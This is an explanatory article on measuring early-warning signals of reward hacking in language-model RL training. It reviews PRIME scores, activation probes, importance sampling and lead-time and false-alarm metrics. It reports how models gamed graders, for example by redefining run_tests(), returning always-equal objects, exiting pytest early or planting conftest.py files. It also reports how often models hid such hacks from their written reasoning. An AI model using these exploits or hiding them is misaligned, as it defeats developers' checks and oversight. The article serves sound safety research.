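# Measuring lead time and false-alarm rates of reward hacking precursor signals

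## What reward hacking is and what an early alarm must do

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns high reward in training without doing the intended task. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program scores the system's attempts and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring program has a flaw, an attempt that exploits it scores as well as one that does the task, and training reinforces both. Several research groups report that something measurable changes in a language model before hacking becomes common, so a developer who watched for it could step in early. An alarm like this is more useful the earlier it comes and the less often it goes off when no hacking follows.

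### The training loop

A language model first learns from a large body of text. Reinforcement learning comes next, and it needs a set of tasks, such as programming problems, and a checker that can mark answers without human help. The model attempts each task several times. Each attempt is a *rollout*, and rollouts differ because the model picks every next word partly at random. The checker gives each rollout a number, the reward, which in the simplest version is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-reward rollouts more probable. That is one step, and a run consists of hundreds of them. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) calls this the standard method for training a model after its first pass through text, and writes its goal as maximising J(θ) = E[R(y)], the average reward R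 over the answers y that a model with weights θ gives. The developer's intentions enter this formula only through R.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave a small model 16 programming problems at each step and took 16 rollouts of each, 256 in all. Code that compiled received a reward of 0.5, and code that passed the tests received 3 more. The *training recipe* is the starting model, the order of the tasks and settings such as the learning rate. A run also depends on random choices, which a number called the *seed* fixes. Runs of one recipe with different seeds are repeats. Deng and colleagues trained ten repeats of each recipe they tested, and hacking took over at different steps in different repeats.

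These experiments usually update the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each rollout against the others on the same task by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The model then becomes "more like the answers marked as correct and less like the others", as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it.

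This comparison gives a rare success a great deal of weight. Suppose that fifteen of sixteen rollouts on a hard problem compile but fail, earning 0.5 each, and the sixteenth earns 3.5. After the subtraction and division, the sixteenth scores about +3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. The sixteenth gets the same score whether it solved the problem or fooled the checker. If all sixteen earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, and training cannot reinforce a trick that the model never tries.

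### A model that overwrites its own tests

The benchmark *Steering RL Training* contains a loophole that lets a model grade its own code. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, receives a LeetCode programming problem. The problem ends with a note that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution, but it doesn't show the function. The grading software has its own run_tests(), which contains the test cases. If the model's code also defines a function with that name, the grader runs the model's version instead. During training, some of the model's versions contained little more than a "return" or a "pass". Others printed results without checking them, or tested a handful of cases with hard-coded answers.

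Nobody told the model it could do this. Before training, 0.09% of its rollouts hacked or tried to, or roughly one every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. By step 80 to 100, hacks outnumbered correct solutions in every run the team observed. After 200 steps, the model hacked about 79% of evaluation problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem but still redefined the tests. A copy trained with the loophole closed almost never hacked.

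The *proxy reward* is the reward used in training. The *gold reward* is a stricter measure of the intended task, which the developer keeps out of training and uses as the reference. For the LeetCode model, it would come from the original tests, run where the model's code cannot reach them. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) writes the proxy as R and the gold as R\*, both between 0 and 1, and counts a rollout as a hack when R is at least 0.8 and R\* is below 0.1. The *hack rate* is the share of rollouts at a training step that are hacks. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler definition. The model must combine given numbers into a target and can edit the file that checks the result. The proxy is 1 if the checking file returns "True", the gold is 1 if the calculation is correct, and a hack is a rollout where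 the proxy is 1 and the gold is 0.

At first the proxy and gold rewards rise together, because honest improvement raises both, but later they diverge. When Beigi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model against a test suite with known holes, the share of solutions passing the proxy rose to 0.86, while the share passing the gold tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then collapsed to 0.12. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a milder split in a model trained on medical questions against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Its gold score, on a separate benchmark, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell by about three points, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. A decline that small is much harder to date than a collapse, which makes it harder to measure how early an alarm came.

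A developer who could watch the gold reward throughout training would hardly need an alarm, but Khalifa and colleagues point out that this reward is often hard or impossible to compute. They therefore built a puzzle where it is easy to compute. In ordinary training, developers may see only the proxy reward, which looks like success when it rises.

### What can happen to an alarm

A *precursor signal* is a quantity, measured during training, that someone claims will change before hacking begins. The *alarm* is the first step at which the signal crosses a chosen threshold. *Onset* is the step at which hacking begins under a stated rule. Some groups place onset where a quarter of rollouts are hacks, and others where half are. *Lead time* is the onset step minus the alarm step, so it is negative when the alarm comes after onset. The following outcomes are possible for an alarm in an invented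 run of 200 steps.

| Alarm at step | Onset at step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 90 | early, with a lead time of 30 |
| 110 | 90 | late, with a lead time of −20 |
| none | 90 | missed |
| 60 | none | false alarm |
| none | none | rightly silent |

Filling in the bottom two rows requires *clean runs*, training runs in which no reward hacking occurs. Closing the loophole produces them, as in *Steering RL Training*. Some runs also stay clean with the loophole open. Of eight off-the-shelf models that Khalifa and colleagues trained directly on their puzzle, only two learned to hack. The other six are a harder test for a signal than runs with the loophole closed, because those models could have hacked too. A run can be called clean only up to a stated horizon. If a run stops at step 200 but would have started hacking at step 220, an alarm at step 190 would be counted as false only because the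 run ended too soon.

To judge a signal across many runs without settling on one threshold, researchers plot the share of hacking runs it catches against the share of clean runs in which it fires, for every threshold. This plot is the ROC curve, and the area under it, the *AUC*, is the chance that the signal is higher in a randomly chosen hacking run than in a randomly chosen clean one. A signal no better than chance scores 0.5, and one that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1. The research group EleutherAI reports an AUC of 1 for its signal on 6 cases in which a type of exploit took hold and 10 in which it did not, so the signal ranked all 60 possible pairs correctly. EleutherAI also warns that most of the 10 were too easy, because they came from models that had never trained on exploits.

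An AUC does not measure time, and its meaning depends on which cases were compared. *Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking*, a 2026 post, reports an AUC of 0.998 for a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Each case was a single rollout from a model that had already learned to hack, and the probe separated the hacked rollouts from the honest ones. The score is very good for detection, but it is not evidence either way about lead time.

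### Why neither number stands alone

A developer would learn nothing from a rule that raises the alarm at step 1 of every run, because it fires whether or not hacking follows. Yet the rule would never miss a case of hacking, and its lead time would be long. In the experiments of Beigi and colleagues, sustained hacking began near step 164, so the rule would have had a lead time of 163 steps, about four times the 40 they report for their own signal. A rule that never fires is equally useless, although it raises no false alarms.

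Lowering a signal's alarm threshold generally produces earlier alarms but also more false ones, so neither the lead time nor the false-alarm rate means much unless the other is reported at the same threshold. Misses should be reported too, because a signal that misses half of all hacking runs can still have a long average lead time if the average covers only the runs where the alarm came early.

How much lead time is enough depends on what the developer would do with it. The runs in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours for 200 steps. At that pace, 40 steps take about 36 minutes, which is enough time to pause the run and read some rollouts if someone is on duty. A false alarm causes the same pause, and if there are many false alarms, people will stop pausing the run when an alarm goes off.

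### Candidate signals, and the disagreement about them

Some candidate signals are quantities that training software can easily log. One is the model's divergence from its starting point, meaning how far its probabilities for the next word have moved since training began; the update in *DeepSeekMath* already includes a penalty on it, with a weight of 0.04. Others are response length and entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it strongly favors one. Other proposals use internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes to produce each word. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that signs of hacking often appear in these activations earlier than in the final output. That finding concerns timing within a single answer. An alarm for a training run has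 to come earlier in training, and whether activations can provide one needs separate evidence.

Beigi and colleagues make the separate claim that the signals come first. In their account, a model learns what the checker will accept, and where this differs from a correct solution, before it regularly exploits the difference. Questioning successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at particular training steps, can reveal that knowledge while the hack rate is still low.

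*Linear Probes Add Little for Verifiable Reward Hacking* argues that checking outputs is enough when a program can verify the answer. In its experiment, the model hacked the reward by copying a number from the prompt, and a simple string comparison caught every instance. The probe added nothing to this check. Just before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.565. The experiment used one very small model, one arithmetic task and a single seed, and its author presents the result as a strong hint.

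Deng and colleagues prefer to forecast reward hacking before a training run begins, while the developer can still choose a different recipe. They fit a simulator to a few low-compute runs and use it to predict when hacking will take over under an untried recipe.

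## The case that models recognise an exploit before they use it

Training can reinforce a hack that a model found by accident, because the model gets the same reward whether or not it understands why the hack worked. Beigi and colleagues argue that in their experiments, models understood why a hack would work before they used it. Each reward carries a little information about the grader, so a model can gradually learn how the grader works. They call the ability to understand the grader Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation (PRIME). A model with this ability isn't necessarily hacking, because it can also use the ability to write correct code that passes.

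### Three holes in the test suite

Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, with GRPO on about 3,200 competitive programming problems. They gave the model the problem statement but no information about the tests or their flaws. The proxy reward was the fraction of tests it passed in an incomplete suite run under pytest, a common Python testing tool. The gold reward came from the complete suite.

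The incomplete suite had three known flaws. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three and explains how they work. A program can return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with an expected answer succeeds. It can shut down the test process with a success code before pytest records a failure. Or it can include a file named conftest.py, which pytest loads automatically and which can rewrite failures as passes. None of these tricks depends on the problem, so a model that has learned one can get the reward on almost any task.

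### What the scores measure

Beigi and colleagues split PRIME into three components. *Correctness self-assessment* is whether the model clearly states if a program does the task. *Proxy recognition* is whether it can predict what a limited test suite will accept or miss. *Exploit reasoning* is whether it can name a specific way a wrong program would pass. Two judge models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, score each component from 0 to 5. Human annotators checked 600 examples and agreed with the judges 92% of the time on whether a score should be at least 4.

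The judges can look for the components in the chain of thought that the model writes before its answers during training. This takes no extra questions, but it misses whatever the model leaves unwritten. Beigi and colleagues therefore rely mostly on direct questions. They show a checkpoint a problem and a finished program, and ask whether the program solves the problem, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether some mechanism would let it pass without solving the problem. The model sees no test results or rewards. The programs include honest solutions and ordinary failures as well as hacks. The problems and programs stay the same at every checkpoint, so a change in the answers reflects a change in the model.

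About 33% of the exploit reasoning elicited by direct questions was missing from the chain of thought. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap for the hacks themselves. After they trained a version of the same 14-billion-parameter model, 30% of its confirmed hacks were hidden or disguised in its written reasoning. The share was close to 100% for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

The third measurement uses the model's activations just before it answers one of the questions. For each component, Beigi and colleagues average the activations on examples that scored 4 or 5, and subtract the average on examples that scored 0 or 1:

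v = mean(h | score ≥ 4) − mean(h | score ≤ 1)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the network, and v is a direction in the same space. The further a new activation lies along v, the stronger the evidence for that component. On held-out examples, this method picked out the high-scoring answers with an AUC of 0.86 for correctness self-assessment, 0.90 for proxy recognition and 0.85 for exploit reasoning.

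### The order of events

Beigi and colleagues treat each component as having emerged when it crosses a threshold of 0.25. Under direct questions, correctness self-assessment crossed it near step 27, proxy recognition near step 47 and exploit reasoning near step 103. Sustained hacking, which they define as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The activation scores rose in the same order and slightly earlier, near steps 22, 43 and 96. However, the directions used to compute those scores came from a checkpoint at step 200, well after sustained hacking began.

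The crossing at step 27 doesn't show that the model's verdicts were correct. The judges reward a clear and well-argued verdict, and their instructions forbid them to consult test results, so a confident wrong verdict can score highly. At step 40, the model's reasoning still treated 82% of the hacked programs in the fixed set as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the program was wrong. So early in training the model had begun to give verdicts, but its verdicts on hacked programs were mostly wrong. Exploit reasoning is a stricter test, because an answer must name a specific mechanism to score 4.

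Beigi and colleagues give evidence that recognition becomes widespread before hacking becomes frequent, but not that it precedes the first hack. In one of their examples, the model hacks at step 40 by returning an object that compares equal to anything, about 60 steps before the exploit-reasoning score crosses its threshold. Widespread recognition before frequent hacking would still be enough for an alarm, since a developer can stop a run after a few rollouts have hacked.

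To get a single alarm, they combine the components into a joint score, Φ. They take only the hacked programs in the fixed set, D, and count how often the model's answers score at least 4 on all three components:

Φ = (number of programs in D with C ≥ 4, P ≥ 4 and E ≥ 4) / (number of programs in D)

The joint score combines the scores for correctness self-assessment (C), proxy recognition (P) and exploit reasoning (E). It is about 0.15 in an honest model. It crossed 0.35 near step 124, which gives the lead of about 40 steps, and levelled off near 0.77. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive and report the same order of events for nearby values. Both curves are averages over runs and the two thresholds differ, and either factor can lengthen or shorten the measured lead.

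### Checkpoints that look equally quiet

Many quantities rise during training, and one that has nothing to do with hacking can still cross its threshold before the hack rate does. So Beigi and colleagues also asked whether the joint score predicts anything that the current hack rate does not. They sorted 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and recorded the hack rate 20 steps later.

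| Hack rate now | Later hack rate, low score | Later hack rate, middle score | Later hack rate, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 5–15% | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 15–30% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Among checkpoints with a hack rate under 5%, those with a high score had a hack rate of 37% twenty steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. Checkpoints that were already hacking 15 to 30% of the time but had a low score were at 25%. A developer who watched only the hack rate would have wrongly expected this last group to hack more than the high-score group.

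This is the best evidence that the score provides information of its own. It would be stronger if the grid also held the training step fixed. High scores and hacking both come mostly late in training, so within one recipe the step number alone might predict much of the same rise. Comparing repeated runs of the recipe at the same step could separate the two explanations. Beigi and colleagues don't report the number of seeds for any model. A typical run had only about 164 steps before onset, so they must have pooled several runs to get 200 checkpoints, unless they saved more than one per step.

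### What happens when the reward changes

If the score reflects an understanding of the grader, it should change when the grader changes. At step 180, when the hack rate was 0.40 and the joint score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards, without telling them about the change.

In three copies, they closed two of the exploits and left one open. Hacking moved to the open exploit, which made up 85 to 91% of all hacks 60 steps later. Reasoning about that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use did. This supports the claimed order better than the main run does, because the score and the behaviour concern the same exploit. However, the lead is much shorter than 40 steps, and it comes from a model that already hacked often.

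Beigi and colleagues trained another copy on the gold reward. Its hack rate fell to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, while the joint score stayed near 0.73. To test whether that high score was a false alarm, they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps. Sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. They read the persistent score as a sign that gold training had suppressed hacking without removing the ability to hack.

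The fast return of hacking also has a simpler explanation. A model with a 3% hack rate hacks often enough for training to reinforce it. In a group of sixteen rollouts, the chance of at least one hack is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. At 0.09%, the LeetCode model's hack rate before training in *Steering RL Training*, the chance is about 1.4%. Hacking could therefore have returned quickly even if the model's understanding of the grader played no part. A model with the same 3% hack rate but a low joint score would be a useful comparison, but none of the branches provided one.

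When the reward was a random number between 0 and 1, the joint score fell back to about 0.15 over 70 steps, and hacking stayed between 4 and 7%. When all three exploits stopped working but the ordinary tests still counted, the score remained at 0.73. Beigi and colleagues conclude that any consistent reward, honest or not, preserves the ability. Random rewards may also have made the model worse at giving clear written answers, which would lower the score even if the ability remained.

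### Removing the directions

The activation measurements allow an experiment on cause as well as timing. Beigi and colleagues chose one layer for each component and subtracted the part of the activation that lies along its direction:

h′ = h − α (v·h / ‖v‖²) v

The number α sets how much of the PRIME directions to remove. Removing all three lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions or directions fitted to shuffled labels did. On tasks without a flawed grader, coding accuracy fell only from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with coding success cut it to 0.44. Adding the PRIME directions instead increased hacking.

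Removing the directions also reduced solutions that passed the flawed tests but only part of the complete suite, and ordinary failures increased, so Beigi and colleagues do not recommend it as a fix. The result shows that the directions matter in a model that is already hacking, but not whether they developed before the hacking began.

Directions that have nothing to do with graders can matter too. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) built a direction from stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, with no hacking in them. On one impossible coding problem, Qwen3.6-27B cheated in 97% of attempts, and subtracting a moderate amount of this direction reduced that to 39%. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer. In the same model, the signal separated cheating attempts from honest failures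 about five turns before the cheat. That lead is within one attempt, not across training, and it did not hold in GPT-OSS-20B, where honest failures looked the same as hacks. So a model may know an exploit for a long time and use it only when honest attempts keep failing. If so, a developer could not predict when hacking will start from the PRIME score alone.

### Other models and other laboratories

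Beigi and colleagues repeated the training on other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B ended with a joint score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 0.08. The 7B version reached 0.62 and 0.48, and the 14B version 0.78 and 0.65. Base models of similar size from the OLMo and Llama families had results close to those of the 7B Qwen, so the effect isn't limited to one family. A higher joint score didn't always mean more hacking. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest joint score, 0.82, but a hack rate of only 0.48. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training suppressed some of the hacking it was capable of.

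They also found that the joint score tracks misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, explaining 77% of the variance across checkpoints, but they describe this as a correlation. They also acknowledge that every experiment used coding tasks, pytest rewards and exploits known in advance, and that PRIME may not be the only cause of the hacking.

No other group appears to have published a replication between June and early December 2026. The closest work is by Hu and colleagues, who used the same exploits, problems from the same collection, GRPO and a 14B model of the same family, but did not track PRIME through training. They found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could identify the tricks as reward hacks in a multiple-choice test before any reinforcement learning. That fits the idea that recognition comes before use, but recognition that is present from step 0 cannot be used to predict when hacking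 will begin. PRIME's open questions are harder because the model has to supply the mechanism itself, which is presumably why the joint score starts low enough to rise.

A model's answer also depends on how the question is worded. Hu and colleagues trained the 7B model under a prompt that condemned hacking. Afterwards, it still called the tricks hacks when asked factual questions, but when asked about its own use of a trick, it more often described the trick as a way to prevent hacking. Beigi and colleagues ask about "a submitted solution" without saying who wrote it, which probably avoids this problem.

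One of Hu and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with PRIME. Their models that went through reinforcement learning without first reading about the exploits rarely passed even the flawed tests. The models that did learn to hack had been told about the exploits in synthetic documents or the system prompt. Beigi and colleagues' model had neither source and still reached a hack rate of about 0.65. The reward may account for the difference. Hu and colleagues used only hard problems and gave the main reward for passing outright, while Beigi and colleagues gave credit for each test passed, which gives a model much more information about what the grader accepts. If so, the gradual build-up seen in PRIME may not appear under all-or-nothing rewards.

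Knowing an exploit does not always lead to using it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, taught four models about the same three exploits through synthetic documents. The models then mentioned these exploits 25 to 30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7% for models without the documents. Each model went through reinforcement learning twice. The two Olmo models learned to hack in every run, while the two GPT-OSS models never did. If an alarm had fired on this knowledge in all eight runs, four would have been false alarms.

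Something like proxy recognition also develops outside small pytest experiments, in the training of much larger models. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (March 2026), OpenAI examined part of the training of o3, a reasoning model, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about rewards, grading and oversight, and it searched its environment for a grader more often. Successful reward hacking stayed very low throughout this period and did not rise as the reasoning increased.

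*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports an order that looks like the reverse of PRIME's. Wu and Tang let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, overwrite the function that tested their code, and many rollouts tried to do so from the first step. Most of these rewrites failed because they contained checks that the model's own solution could not pass. Around step 10, the models turned to honest attempts, which seldom succeeded on medium and hard problems. Around step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, now with versions that just printed a message and passed. The pattern held across five seeds of each model.

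Beigi and colleagues could answer that the models hacked successfully only once they had learned what the grader would accept. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what passes, though they did not test this by questioning checkpoints. They measured activation along a direction associated with taking shortcuts, and it rose together with the hack rate, not clearly ahead of it.

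## The case that a rare exploit's probability can be tracked before it shows

Beigi and colleagues tested whether a model understands an exploit. EleutherAI tried to measure the probability that a model will use an exploit it has not yet used in any rollout, which is closer to the hack itself than understanding is. If that probability rises from one checkpoint to the next, a developer could react before the first hack appears.

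Counting hacks in sampled rollouts will usually miss an early rise in a rare exploit's probability. Suppose an exploit has a probability of one in a million, and a developer samples 4,000 rollouts from a checkpoint. The chance of seeing the exploit at least once is 0.4%. If its probability then rises a hundredfold, the chance of seeing it in another 4,000 rollouts is still only 33%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably measuring a probability of one in 100,000 takes about a million samples.

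### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. To apply it here, a researcher supplies the first words of reasoning about an exploit and lets the model continue, which makes exploits much more common. The researcher then corrects the estimate for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself.

Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the opening y, and r(y) the chance that a rollout starting with y ends in an exploit. The exploit's overall probability is the sum over all openings:

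P = Σ p(y) r(y)

Now take the openings from another source, which writes y with probability q(y). Multiplying and dividing by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(y) · [p(y) / q(y)] · r(y)

This is an average over openings from the new source, so m rollouts are enough to estimate it:

P̂ = (1/m) Σ Eᵢ · p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Eᵢ is 1 if rollout i exploits the grader and 0 otherwise. The ratio p/q is the rollout's weight. If the source produces an opening 50,000 times as often as the model does, an exploit that follows it has a weight of 1/50,000.

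Suppose that a model writes an exploit-minded opening once in 100,000 rollouts, that one in ten of those rollouts ends in an exploit, and that no other opening leads to one. The true probability of an exploit is then one in a million. A second source writes the same opening half the time. If the model continues 1,000 of this source's openings, about 500 will be exploit-minded and about 50 of those rollouts will end in an exploit. Each exploit is weighted by the model's probability of writing the opening divided by the source's, which is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. The weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 rollouts gives the true probability of one in a million. Sampling from the model alone would take a million rollouts to produce one exploit on average.

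### Why the estimate is usually too low

Now suppose the same model can also exploit the grader by accident. It writes an ordinary opening in 99% of rollouts, and one in 10,000 of those rollouts ends in an exploit. The true probability of an exploit is now about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher than before. But the second source, which favours exploit-minded reasoning, writes the ordinary opening only once in 10,000 tries. The chance that 1,000 rollouts from this source include even one accidental exploit is about one in 100,000, so the estimate almost always stays near one in a million.

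If an accidental exploit appears, its weight is 0.99 / 0.0001, or 9,900, and the estimate jumps to 9.9, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Averaged over endless repetitions, these rare jumps offset the low estimates, so the method is unbiased, but nearly every individual estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples a rare event needs. Under fairly general conditions the number is about e^D, where

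D = Σ a(y) ln[a(y) / b(y)]

Here a(y) is the share of the model's own exploits that start with y, and b(y) is the chance that a rollout from the new source starts with y and ends in an exploit. In the example, D is about 18.2, so the method needs roughly 80 million rollouts. With far fewer, the estimate will probably fall short of the true value. Plain counting would find about ten exploits in 100,000 rollouts, so a source of openings that misses the common route can be much worse than no source.

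### Reasoning interpolation

EleutherAI needed openings that lead to exploits but still sound like the model under study, GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Its method, *reasoning interpolation*, fine-tunes a second copy of the model, the donor, on coding problems paired with exploitative solutions, with no reasoning in between. When the donor then attempted the problems with reasoning turned on, it generated the missing reasoning. About 34% of its attempts still exploited the grader, and the reasoning generally included a stated intention to do so. The researchers used the first words of these reasoning traces as openings for the model under study.

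The problems came from a library of about 1,200 coding tasks with 26 types of exploit. Each task has a grader vulnerable to one exploit, a secure grader for comparison, and a hint about the flaw disguised as something like a debugging log. In one type, the grader skips every test if the code contains a certain phrase. In another, it leaves the expected answers where the submitted code can import them. EleutherAI assigned 14 types to training and 10 to testing, and discarded two. Its main analyses cover the eight test types it judged to require deliberate reasoning, because the other two test types can result from bad code.

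The model learned to exploit through supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating example answers. EleutherAI saved checkpoints at logarithmic intervals, close together at first and further apart later. To find the true exploit rate, the researchers sampled 64 rollouts per problem at the first five checkpoints they compared, and 3 rollouts per problem at the last three, where exploits were common.

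| Step | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Estimate ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 | 0.00001 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 | 0.0017 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 | 0.00001 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.18 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 | 1.7 |

Through step 25, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. Only one to ten successful exploits typically determined each of the first three estimates, so they were also unstable, falling a thousandfold between steps 6 and 15. The last three estimates exceeded 1, as in the invented example, because a few weights were very large.

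These errors mean that a very low estimate cannot certify a run as safe, as EleutherAI had hoped it could. In a run of 51,200 rollouts, the estimate at step 1 would predict about 0.00015 exploits, while the measured rate would produce about 15.

The method looked better on four types of exploit that never appeared in direct sampling before step 25. The estimates were already above zero at step 1, and at step 25 the estimated rate was 0.00081, compared with a measured 0.00099. But the measured rate is based on only about four exploits, and the earlier estimates for these types were as erratic as those for other types. They were also only slightly lower than the estimates for types that appeared sooner, so they were little help in predicting which exploits would appear first.

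### What the trend predicted

Estimates that are consistently too low can still show whether a probability is rising. For each exploit type, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates against the logarithm of the step number and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever pass 10%. The rate passed 10% in six cases and did not in ten. The predictions had an AUC of 0.90 with two checkpoints, the later one at about step 5, and 1.00 with a third at about step 14. The overall measured rate passed 10% between steps 44 and 76, so the warning would have come at least 30 steps earlier.

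The openings mattered a great deal. EleutherAI also tried reasoning from a fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B, a model from another family, and reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request.

| Source of openings | AUC by about step 5 | AUC by about step 14 | Exploit rate after 5 words | Exploit rate after 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 4.1% | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B | 0.63 | 0.82 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
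| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.5% | 0.9% |

At step 1, GPT-OSS-20b would write a typical five-word opening from its own copy about once in seven million tries. The rate was about one in three trillion for Claude's openings and even lower for Qwen's. A simpler baseline tracked the probability of example exploits with no reasoning before them and did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

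This comparison omits one baseline, the trend in plain exploit counts. The measured exploit rate had risen about fifteenfold between steps 1 and 15, so that trend might also have predicted the outcome. Importance sampling would still have taken less compute, since it used one to three rollouts for each problem and opening length, while the counts used 64 per problem.

EleutherAI calls the prediction result inconclusive because there were few cases and most of the negatives were too easy. Only two of the ten negatives were exploit types that failed to take hold in the exploit-trained model. EleutherAI also describes that model's training data inconsistently, as the 14 training types in one place and the 611 problems of the test set in another, and the reported step and epoch counts fit the second description. If that description is correct, the model was trained on the same exploits whose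 emergence the slopes were supposed to predict.

### Early exploits look accidental

To find out why the early estimates were so low, EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind directly sampled exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the reasoning for three of the four exploits at step 6, or for 35 of the 56 at step 15. By step 44, the share without one had fallen to 17% of 192 exploits, and the first such word typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning.

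Early on, then, most exploits came from reasoning that looked harmless but happened to end in exploitative code. The donor's openings, which mention an exploit almost immediately, rarely lead to that kind of reasoning, so the estimates track something closer to the probability of deliberate hacking. EleutherAI suggests that this probability may predict later hacking even though only a minority of exploits are deliberate at first.

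However, a word search can misclassify hacks. In the step-40 hack that Beigi and colleagues describe, the model writes in its reasoning that its always-equal object works by "ensuring equality with the target", and it seems to treat this as a correct solution. EleutherAI's search would probably have counted this as a hack without exploit reasoning, even though the model built the trick on purpose. Some early exploits that look accidental may also have been deliberate. If so, openings that describe a trick as ordinary programming might cover the common route better than openings that talk about cheating.

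### Finding the missing route

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) improved importance sampling for models that are no longer training. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, they made an unsafe version of a model by adding a direction to its activations. In some configurations, the unsafe version writes the first words and the original model continues, much as in reasoning interpolation. An automatic search chooses how strongly to steer and when to hand over, so that the harmful answers resemble those the original would give. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

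*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. The researchers trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event while penalising it for drifting from the original. In the setting where results were easiest to check, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting for events rarer than one in ten million, even including the training of the copy. The models were small, with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers could establish the events' true probabilities independently. They warn that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the copy has missed an important way of producing the event, because what it misses never appears in the sample. A developer who gets a low estimate therefore cannot tell from the weights alone whether the exploit is rare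 or the copy has missed a way of reaching it. Searching for rare inputs instead of rare answers can fail similarly. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the search often finds no trigger for the rarest targets, so the estimate falls to zero.

Liu and colleagues' method generates many answers in parallel from the original model, without a second source. It pauses at intervals to copy the partial answers that look most likely to reach the event, drop some of the others, and adjust the answers' weights to compensate. Since it doesn't assume that an exploit starts with exploit-minded reasoning, it might suit accidental hacks better. It would still need some sign, before the code is finished, that harmless-looking reasoning will lead to an exploit.

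*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates across prompts. It measured how likely each of a few hundred prompts was to produce a harmful answer, and used the highest probabilities to predict the worst case among many more prompts. When it forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of its misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. This method assumes the model stays fixed, but an alarm for reward hacking must forecast behavior as the model changes.

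### Would the probability rise in reinforcement learning?

No published work up to early December 2026 appears to have tested reasoning interpolation in reinforcement learning. EleutherAI first tried to produce hacking with reinforcement learning, but in its *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. Supervised fine-tuning was faster and gave more predictable learning curves.

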